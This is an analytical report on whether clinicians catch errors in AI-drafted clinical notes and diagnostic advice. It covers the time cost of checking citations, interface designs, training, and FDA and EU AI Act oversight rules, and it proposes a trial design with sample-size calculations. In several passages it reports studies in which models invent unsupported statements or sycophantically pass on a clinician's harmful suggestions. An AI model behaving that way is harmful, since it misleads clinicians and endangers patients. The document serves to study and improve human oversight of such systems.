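Bedi and colleagues' figures imply that an average summary of a consultation has about 27 sentences. Assume that each sentence makes one statement and has a link, and that opening the link, reading the source and returning takes 10 seconds. The closest measurement comes from their clinicians, who took 8.4 seconds per source sentence to read the source and edit the summary. Assume also that a reader who opens the link behind an invented or altered statement recognises the error 80% of the time.

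Opening every link then takes 4.5 minutes per note. The time spent per error depends on how common errors are. In Bedi and colleagues' consultation summaries, 4.4% of sentences were unsupported. Fox and colleagues cite a lower rate of 1.47%, from a study in which doctors annotated almost 13,000 sentences. The other two rates in the table are assumptions about better systems.

| Share of statements that are wrong | Errors per note | Notes checked per error found | Minutes per error found |
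|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (measured) | 1.19 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 1.47% (measured) | 0.40 | 3.1 | 14 |
| 0.5% (assumed) | 0.14 | 9.3 | 42 |
| 0.1% (assumed) | 0.03 | 46 | 208 |

Each time the error rate halves, the time needed to find an error doubles. At the lowest rate, a physician would spend almost three and a half hours opening links to find one error. The actual time would probably be longer, because someone who has opened a thousand correct links is unlikely to read the next one as carefully as the first.

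Many of the errors found would also be trivial. In the physicians' audit of 356 notes, 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Some of these errors may have been omissions, which links could not expose. Even if links exposed them all, checking at 4.5 minutes per note would take about 85 minutes for each note found with such an error. That may be worthwhile to catch a fatal drug error, but the physician also has to spend 4.5 minutes on every ordinary note.

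Checking also uses up the time that AI drafts are meant to save. In *For the record*, editing an AI draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations, so opening every link would double the work if clinicians also did their usual editing. Even a note written by a human took clinicians more than 1.5 minutes to read and edit in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022).

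Replies to patients leave even less time for opening sources. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply at NYU, and opening two source links would use up that time. Other studies found no saving. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes one in which drafts lengthened reading time and left reply time unchanged. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply without one.

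Physicians can spend less time per error found by opening only some of the links. Suppose that six of the 27 statements concern drugs, allergies or new diagnoses, and that these six contain half of the errors. Opening only those links takes one minute per note, and at an error rate of 1.47% the time per error found falls from 14 minutes to about six, but the other half of the errors go unchecked. Opening links only when a statement is surprising also saves time, but it reduces the time per error found only if wrong statements are more surprising than right ones. If invented details look as ordinary as the rest of the note, each error still takes 14 minutes to find, and the physician finds fewer of them.

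## Ways of presenting evidence that may expose errors

Clinicians open few of the sources an AI cites, and most lack the time to open them all. Researchers have therefore proposed changing what clinicians see on the screen, or what they must do, before they accept an answer. Each change addresses a point where a clinician may miss an error or fail to correct it.

| Change | What the clinician sees | Link it should repair | Main evidence |
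|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation | Arguments for and against the answer | The aid looks different when the answer is wrong | Lay people; clinicians with a related format |
| Own answer first | The AI's answer, after entering one's own | The clinician looks harder when the answers differ | Clinicians |
| Compulsory check | A question or task before accepting advice | The clinician looks at the aid | Mostly non-clinical tasks |
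| Uncertainty marks | Highlights on doubtful sentences | The aid looks different when the answer is wrong | Three clinicians; computer simulations |
| Weak-search warning | A notice that the search found little | The aid looks different when the answer is wrong | A proposal; indirect evidence from CORA |
| Citation checker | A flag where the source does not support the statement | The clinician looks at the right source | Comparisons with doctors' verdicts |

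### Arguments for and against the answer

In the invented Fabry case, an explanation that also included evidence against the answer might have noted that pain since childhood is a poor fit for Sjögren's disease.

In May 2026, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this format in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, but not with clinicians. They recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every right judgement.

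The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five formats. One group saw only the answer. Three groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the raw text it wrote before answering), a summary of that trace, or an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards to defend the answer. The last group saw up to 250 words arguing for the answer and up to 250 arguing against it.

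| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were right. The figures fit this conclusion for one-sided explanations, although acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 3.8 points. But reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which does not fit the conclusion. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lowest with the two-sided format (40.9%), followed by reasoning traces (41.9%).

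Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when given two-sided explanations, but the evidence is weak. Going by the percentages, they accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers with two-sided explanations and 52 of 96 with no explanation. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 21 percentage points fewer wrong answers accepted to 7 points more. The summaries also improved judgements of both right and wrong answers, though by smaller margins, so Palod and colleagues are mistaken in describing two-sided explanations as the only format that did.

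The two-sided format also led people to reject more of the AI's correct answers than traces did (32% against 25%). Overall accuracy was 60.4% for both formats because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged about 66% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 72% with traces.

A model that has to argue against every answer will produce objections even when the answer is right. For one integral that the AI had solved correctly, the case against the answer listed possible slips, such as forgetting to halve the result. Two-sided explanations help only if such objections are visibly weaker when the answer is right. They may also unsettle people who know the subject. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation and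 61.5% with a two-sided one, though these percentages probably come from few judgements. Clinicians working in their own field may resemble this group more than the other participants. They would also need about two minutes to read 500 words.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a related format, in which 70 US physicians used a version of GPT-4 that assessed a written case, compared its view with the physician's, and criticised both. Physicians scored 82% or 85% with it, depending on whether they or the AI went first, and 75% with ordinary resources such as PubMed. When physicians answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 8%. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show whether the criticism exposed any.

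### Asking for the clinician's own answer first

A physician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can tell at once when the two disagree, which is a reason to look more closely. Xu and colleagues recommended this order after their dermatology experiment, in which showing the AI's answer first seemed to increase deference to it.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of presenting AI advice, using an AI that got steadily worse. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's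 advice before listening. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer.

On the last ten recordings, accuracy was 64.6% among those who saw the advice first and 52.1% among those who answered first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so the group that answered first accepted wrong advice 48% of the time. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the researchers had expected the group that answered first to do better. The unaided answers did not become less accurate as the AI failed, so participants lost accuracy by abandoning right answers. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI.

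The screen showed no explanation or citation, so participants who noticed a disagreement could check only the recording. Answering before seeing the AI's output might work better with an aid that helps settle the disagreement. But answering first did not clearly help the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study. Overall scores were similar in both orders, but physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% CI, 1.1 to 16). Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians who followed the instructions, it took 92 seconds longer.

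Having the physician answer first can also bias the AI's answer. In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians pasted their own answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48%, compared with 3% when the AI answered first.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used simulations with 61 published cases to measure how clinicians' input affects models' diagnoses. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses lacked the right one, the models' lists included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o, an older model. The rate hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the clinician's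 and the model's judgements separately before either is given the other's, but only as a hypothesis. Software could do this by storing the clinician's answer without sending it to the model.

### Requiring a check before accepting advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people stop and think before they accept advice. The software may, for example, delay the explanation or ask a question. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, suggests asking, "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?"

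Experiments outside medicine support the idea. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations among 199 people and found that forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people less likely to accept correct advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, expects healthcare professionals to tolerate such friction better than consumers do.

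To save time, software could require a check only when a clinician wants to change their own answer to the AI's. In the worked example of 1,000 cases, the clinician without an aid made 153 changes for the better and 21 for the worse, so the check would appear 174 times instead of 1,000. A check that prevented all 21 bad changes would still lower overall accuracy if it also deterred more than 21 of the 153 good ones, or about 14%. It would also never appear when the clinician and the AI made the same mistake.

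Forcing designs do not always work on medical questions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

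Cognitive forcing may work better for some tasks than others because some answers are easier to check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw part of the AI's explanation than when they saw none, and fewer still when they saw all of it. A proposed path is easy to check once it is all on the screen. A physician can check an aspirin dose against a guideline almost as easily, but checking a diagnosis of Sjögren's disease means working through the case again.

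Requiring clinicians to check evidence also can't make that evidence less misleading. Chanda and colleagues required physicians to rate every passage that CORA cited, but the physicians still abandoned most of their correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

### Marking doubtful passages and weak searches

Software could mark the sentences most likely to be wrong so that clinicians know which ones to check. But the model's own stated confidence is a poor way to identify them. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that language models are often overconfident, particularly on specialised subjects. They also cite an experiment in which confidence scores changed people's trust but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were the same.

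Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and mark whatever changes. Lopez and colleagues ran each simulated case 20 times with harmful suggestions from a fictional inexperienced clinician, then kept only the recommendations that a model repeated in more than half of the runs. The share of suggestions that models passed on fell from 32.1% to 5.3% for potentially fatal ones and from 54.6% to 23.0% for those that could cause moderate harm. Software that marked unstable recommendations would therefore have left about two-fifths of the moderately harmful ones unmarked, and it would need 20 times as much computing as a single run.

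Marking suspect sentences also helps only if it changes what clinicians do. In Bedi and colleagues' study of AI summaries, three clinicians corrected invented sentences no more often when they were flagged than when they were not. Clinicians might even scrutinize an unmarked sentence less than they would if nothing on the screen were marked.

A warning about a weak search would address a different problem, that the retrieved documents may not contain the answer. Cusacovich and colleagues propose flags for incomplete evidence, along with clearer displays of uncertainty. CORA already used a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages were sufficient. The model rated them sufficient for only 45.5% of the question bank, so a warning based on its ratings would have appeared on more than half of the questions, and clinicians might soon have ignored it. The physicians saw only questions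 that had passed this test, 192 in all. CORA still answered 24 of these wrongly, and the warning would not have appeared on any of them.

### A second program that compares statements with sources

A citation checker compares each statement with its source and flags statements that the source does not support. It would do much of the reading that clinicians skip. SourceCheckup showed that a language model can make this comparison about as well as a doctor. The model's judgments differed from the doctors' majority view about 12% of the time.

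Suppose an AI makes 1,000 statements with citations, and 300 of the citations do not support their statements. If a checker misclassifies 12% of the supported statements and 12% of the unsupported ones, it flags 264 unsupported statements and 84 supported ones. A clinician who opens only the flagged sources then has 348 to read instead of 1,000, but misses 36 unsupported statements.

That estimate assumes the checker is no more likely to err on the statements the first model got wrong than on the others. But language models learn from much of the same text and may misread a source in the same way. For example, a checker that also associated aspirin in pregnancy with a start at 12 weeks might not detect that the guideline quotation in Zhang and colleagues' example gave no starting week. If shared tendencies made the checker miss 40% of the unsupported statements, 120 would go unflagged and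 so look sound.

Lopez and colleagues' simulations give indirect evidence of this risk. Asking a model again removed many harmful recommendations, but not those it gave consistently, and a checker built on the same model might well approve them. Using another company's model should reduce the overlap, though perhaps not remove it. Developers can avoid the problem for the simplest errors by using a program without a language model to look up each PubMed number and compare the title. This would catch many of the irrelevant references in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*.

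Even a perfect checker would pass the true statements used to support the wrong diagnosis in the Fabry case. It would also flag many sound statements that are supported elsewhere in the same guideline.

### Training and experience

Hospitals could train clinicians to judge AI output instead of changing how it is displayed. The trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could also use conventional resources. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI, 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect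 the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points.

The training did not make these physicians immune, but both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have lost more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 trained physicians, tested whether training improves diagnostic reasoning when physicians have access to a language model, not whether it helps them resist planted errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a lecture on AI's limitations and a chatbot exercise for 185 medical students. Their accuracy rose after they used the chatbot, but this measures the benefit of the chatbot's advice, not of the lecture. To find out what training does, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give both groups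 some wrong advice.

Experience with AI may make people more sceptical of its advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who had used AI before abandoned 32.3% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, compared with 40.2% for those who had not. With written explanations, however, experienced participants also switched to right advice less often (51.1% against 76.7%). Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, so other differences between them may explain the result.

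Clinical experience has given more protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of moderately experienced readers from 81.3% to 24.8%, almost as large a drop as beginners had. Very experienced readers kept more than half of their accuracy. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training level was strongly protective in breast imaging, but it studied only 20 residents.

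### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians might learn to distrust a faulty AI by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

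In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, but the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

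Physicians who followed the labels saw less evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to show how such patients did without the drug. But in the second, physicians left about 19 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, of whom about 13 would have recovered, so they had good evidence that patients did well without the drug.

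Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The disease was fictitious, so physicians could not draw on what they knew, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. The study also had no comparison group that received labels from another source, so the physicians might have trusted a human colleague's labels just as much. However, on average the physicians did not correct their ratings of the drug, even though they had all the outcomes they needed to do so.

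The physicians saw these outcomes one at a time and had to keep count in their heads. A running tally of recoveries by label and treatment would have made the pattern easier to see, though the experiments did not test one. In real practice, outcomes arrive more slowly and often reach someone else. Only six of the 48 participants in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, even though it had just been wrong ten times in a row. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers, who can compare results across many patients, are better placed to notice such a failure.

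## What regulators ask for and how a developer can test an aid

Before anyone relies on an aid, developers can test whether it helps clinicians catch errors, but regulators give them little reason to do so. In the United States, a developer can keep some software out of medical-device regulation by showing clinicians the basis for its recommendations, even if nobody has measured how many of the wrong ones clinicians then catch.

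### Four conditions for exemption

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. As the FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration) explains, the Act took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
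2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

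All four concern the software's intended purpose, not what clinicians turn out to do with it.

Because of the first condition, software that highlights an abnormality on a scan or judges whether a photographed mole is malignant remains a device, however good its explanations are. The heatmap trials therefore apply to the fourth condition only by analogy. They are still relevant because clinicians in the biased-model trial were misled even though they could review a heatmap that revealed the error. The fourth condition applies directly to citations, written rationales, links to the patient record, and feature scores on routine test results.

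### What the FDA recommends showing

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current guidance, which the FDA issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by providing the information in the left-hand column below, either on the screen or in the labelling. The right-hand column is an inference about the errors each item could reveal.

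| What to show | What a clinician might notice |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, users and patient population | The patient is a child and the software is for adults |
| The inputs it needs, how to obtain them and their required quality | Someone measured or entered a value wrongly |
| How the developer built and validated the algorithm, with what data and results | Nobody has tested it on patients like this one |
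| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected inputs | The recommendation ignores an important finding |

The first three items are the same for every recommendation, so they can show that the software doesn't suit the patient but not that it has made an ordinary mistake. The fourth changes from patient to patient. The FDA also suggests showing how the software applied its logic, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. In the Fabry case, such a display would have shown that pain since childhood did not fit Sjögren's disease, which most literature citations would not reveal.

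Two of the FDA's examples show how the information a program displays can affect whether it counts as a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out those that best match the patient, so it can meet the fourth condition. Another ranks depression treatments similarly but doesn't make the full reports available or identify the best-matching studies, so it is a device. Neither judgement depends on whether clinicians open the reports.

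Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A program that searches a patient's data for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device.

The agency links this exclusion to automation bias, which it says includes both commission and omission errors. According to the agency, urgency increases the bias by leaving too little time to consider other information.

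*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, criticizes the FDA for still supporting this concern with a single aerospace paper from 2004. That is weak support, but trials with clinicians have since provided better evidence that the bias is real. They also suggest that urgency is only part of the problem. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Excluding urgent decisions removes cases where clinicians have no time to check the AI's output, but it doesn't ensure that they check when they do have time.

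The recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the fourth condition in other ways. The FDA adds that "in some cases" developers may need usability testing to find out whether they have met it, but does not specify which cases or what the test should measure. A usability test could show that clinicians find and understand the sources, but it cannot show whether they catch errors if every recommendation in the test is correct.

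### What changed from 2022

The FDA interpreted the same four conditions more strictly in 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the two interpretations and find the largest changes under the third condition. In 2022, the FDA treated software that gave one answer instead of a list of options as a device. It now intends not to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also dropped a statement that risk scores fail the third condition, and it would no longer enforce the device rules for some of them.

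Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA does not define when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. A developer who misjudges this could hide alternatives that would have made a clinician reconsider. But lists have not clearly protected clinicians. In the experiment with 101 radiologists, those who saw ranked lists followed wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw a single diagnosis.

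The agency also moved its discussion of automation bias, and most of its discussion of urgent decisions, from the third condition to the fourth. Covington considers the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged.

The FDA now lets developers disclose less. It asks for a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this because the earlier requirements seemed almost impossible to meet, but they question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. The change could help or hinder clinicians in catching errors. They are more likely to read a short display, but the developer chooses what to leave out and cannot know which detail would have exposed a particular error.

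Neither version of the guidance settles what counts as the "basis" for a language model's recommendation. In one FDA example, mammography software fails the fourth condition partly because clinicians cannot see the key variables that influenced its recommendations. On that reading, the basis is whatever determined the output, and a rationale that omits the influence of a hint in the question does not disclose the basis. Elsewhere the FDA refers to guidelines and published studies, which suggests that the basis is the evidence for the recommendation. A chatbot with good citations could meet the second reading and still fail the first. According to Covington, the guidance does not address how chatbots for clinicians could satisfy the conditions.

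### Whether the possibility of review is enough

A developer meets the fourth condition by making it possible for clinicians to review the basis for an output. Aids are claimed to improve safety because clinicians do review that basis and catch errors as a result, but clinicians can fail to do either. Physicians reviewing long patient records opened about one source link every eight minutes, and in the CORA study most physicians who had the right answer gave it up when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

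Judging the rule only by this standard would be unfair, because disclosure also lets a hospital compare the patients in a validation study with its own and helps investigators work out what went wrong after an injury. The fourth condition determines which software the FDA regulates, and meeting it does not certify that the software is safe. A physician who follows a bad textbook is still responsible for the patient's care, and one can argue that software that shows its sources should be treated like the textbook.

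That is a reasonable defence of the exemption, but it does not support calling the aid a safeguard, because making physicians responsible for an error doesn't help them notice it. Unlike a textbook, the software also proposes a diagnosis for a particular patient and selects passages to fit it. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their campaign concerns regulated devices, but the argument is at least as strong for exempt software, which the FDA does not review before sale.

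The FDA may eventually ask for more evidence about software that does count as a device. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. By November, the agency had received hundreds of comments but had not yet set a policy, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper leaves open which generative functions are devices.

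According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA suggests that tools for patients may carry more risk because patients cannot check the output. This implies that clinicians can check it, which is plausible but needs testing for each product. The paper lists automation bias among the things to examine in benchmarking, which tests software without clinicians. Benchmarking can detect wording that might encourage over-reliance, but it cannot show whether a physician relies on the output too much.

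The FDA also describes five ways to confirm performance in more realistic conditions. Two of them, running the software on past patients' data and running it in a clinic with its output hidden, cannot show whether clinicians catch errors, because no clinician sees the output when making a decision. In a third, clinicians are asked to judge outputs from real cases, so they know to look for faults. The other two, prospective studies and consultations with actors, could each compare clinicians with and without an aid. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the methods reasonable but expects sample size to be the difficulty, a problem on which the FDA has asked for advice.

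### The European oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act sets a more demanding standard on paper. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Developers must enable those people to understand the system's limitations, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

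This duty will cover most medical AI, but it does not apply yet. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device is high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority. Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

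The full duty may not apply to medical devices even after the 2028 date. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal that would make medical device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to these devices only to a limited extent. In September 2026, before a meeting of EU health ministers, the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against removing medical devices from the Act.

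The clause on automation bias requires awareness of the bias, which a developer could try to provide with a warning in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on developers leaves out design and context as causes of the bias. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough.

The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseers about their tendency to trust AI too much and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and record whether they detect and override wrong outputs. Checklists are cheaper, but a system can pass one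 even if its overseers catch no errors. Experiments measure whether overseers catch errors, but they need expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

### A test of the safety claim

A developer who wants to call an aid a safeguard could run such an experiment with written cases, so that no patient is at risk. For each case, the researchers prepare one right and one wrong AI answer, and show some clinicians the right one and others the wrong one. This prevents the wrong answers from falling mainly on hard cases, as they would if the researchers used the AI's natural errors.

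The researchers then cross both answers with the four kinds of evidence that Chanda and colleagues proposed. The Fabry case would give these combinations:

| Evidence shown | Beside the wrong answer (Sjögren's disease) | Beside the right answer (Fabry disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Sjögren's can cause burning pain and reduced sweating | Fabry can cause burning pain from childhood and kidney damage |
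| Merely on-topic | How to treat Sjögren's | How often to give enzyme replacement |
| Contradicting | Sjögren's usually begins in middle age | Fabry is very rare |
| Absent | A notice that the search found no source | The same notice |

A computer randomly assigns each clinician to one of two groups. One group sees the AI's answers with the aid, and the kind of evidence varies at random from case to case. The other group sees the same answers without the aid. Cases in the first group that have no evidence can't replace this second group, because a notice that the search found nothing is a warning to the clinician.

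Clinicians should not learn beforehand that the researchers have planted errors, since people who expect errors look harder for them than they would at work. The researchers can describe the study as an evaluation of a new tool and explain the errors afterwards. The proportion of wrong answers also has to be low, because many clinicians will become suspicious if they see six among 12 cases. Six among 30 is a workable compromise, and takes an hour at two minutes a case.

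Each clinician answers before and after seeing the AI's answer, so that the researchers can report resistance and adoption. The researchers also record how long each clinician takes and which sources they open, without requiring them to open any. If the aid fails, these records help show whether clinicians left the sources unopened or read them and were misled, which matters because the two problems need different remedies.

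### How many clinicians the test needs

Suppose clinicians without the aid miss 50% of the AI's errors, and the developer hopes to cut this to 35%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of wrong-answer decisions needed in each group is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

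Here *p₁* is the share of errors missed without the aid, 0.50, and *p₂* is the share missed with it, 0.35. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. The result is 7.84 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 167.

This assumes that every decision is independent, but a credulous physician will tend to miss several errors and a sceptical one will miss few. The correlation between decisions by the same clinician measures this tendency. With *m* wrong answers per clinician and a correlation of *ρ*, the researchers multiply the sample by:

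*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

With six wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5. The trial then needs about 251 wrong-answer decisions per group, which 42 clinicians can supply. The number rises steeply if the aid does less:

| Errors missed, without and with the aid | Decisions per group if independent | Decisions per group after allowing for correlation | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
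| 50% and 25% | 55 | 83 | 14 |
| 50% and 35% | 167 | 251 | 42 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 578 | 97 |
| 50% and 45% | About 1,560 | About 2,340 | About 390 |

These figures include every decision in which the AI was wrong, but resistance is measured only on those in which the clinician was right at first. In the CORA study, that was 48 of 92 decisions. At that rate, six wrong AI answers per clinician would yield about three usable decisions, and a study would need about 65 clinicians per group to detect a rise in resistance from 50% to 65%.

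Testing each kind of evidence separately requires even more clinicians. With six wrong answers divided among four kinds of evidence, each clinician sees only one or two wrong answers with each kind, so comparing any one kind with no aid would take about 117 clinicians per group. A developer with a smaller budget could drop the contradicting passages from the test if an audit shows that the product hardly ever displays them beside a wrong answer.

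### What result would justify the word "safeguard"

The first requirement is that clinicians with the aid miss clearly fewer errors than those without it. If the trial with 42 clinicians per group finds exactly the hoped-for drop of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval will run from about 4.5 to 25.5 points. That would rule out zero benefit, but the true benefit could still be small. To show a benefit of at least five points, the developer would need about 94 clinicians per group.

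The drop must also hold for the mix of evidence that the real product shows with its wrong answers. The invented figures below describe an aid that works well when the evidence is absent or contradictory, but poorly when the evidence seems to support the error.

| Evidence beside the wrong answer | Errors missed with the aid | Share of wrong answers in the test | Share of wrong answers in the product |
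|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 65% | 25% | 50% |
| Merely on-topic | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| Contradicting | 15% | 25% | 5% |
| Absent | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Average errors missed | | 37.5% | 51% |

If clinicians without the aid miss 50% of errors, the test would appear to show a large benefit, but the product would bring none. The developer therefore has to audit the product's own wrong answers and weight the trial's results accordingly.

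Clinicians using the aid must also keep accepting right answers. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, catching an extra 15% of its errors prevents at most 1.5 bad decisions per 100 cases, and rejecting an extra 1.7% of its right answers would cancel that gain. With 24 right answers per clinician, 90% acceptance and the same correlation, the trial could measure a change in acceptance only to within about five percentage points either way. The developer has to state in advance how much worse a missed error is than a rejected right answer. If it is five times as bad, a drop in acceptance of up to about eight points would be tolerable, and the trial could rule out a larger drop if the observed drop was under about three points.

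The aid also has to catch enough errors to justify the time it takes. If it adds 30 seconds to every case, on the same assumptions clinicians spend 50 more minutes per 100 cases to catch 1.5 more errors, or about 33 minutes per additional error. A hospital might accept that for chemotherapy doses but not for routine replies to patients.

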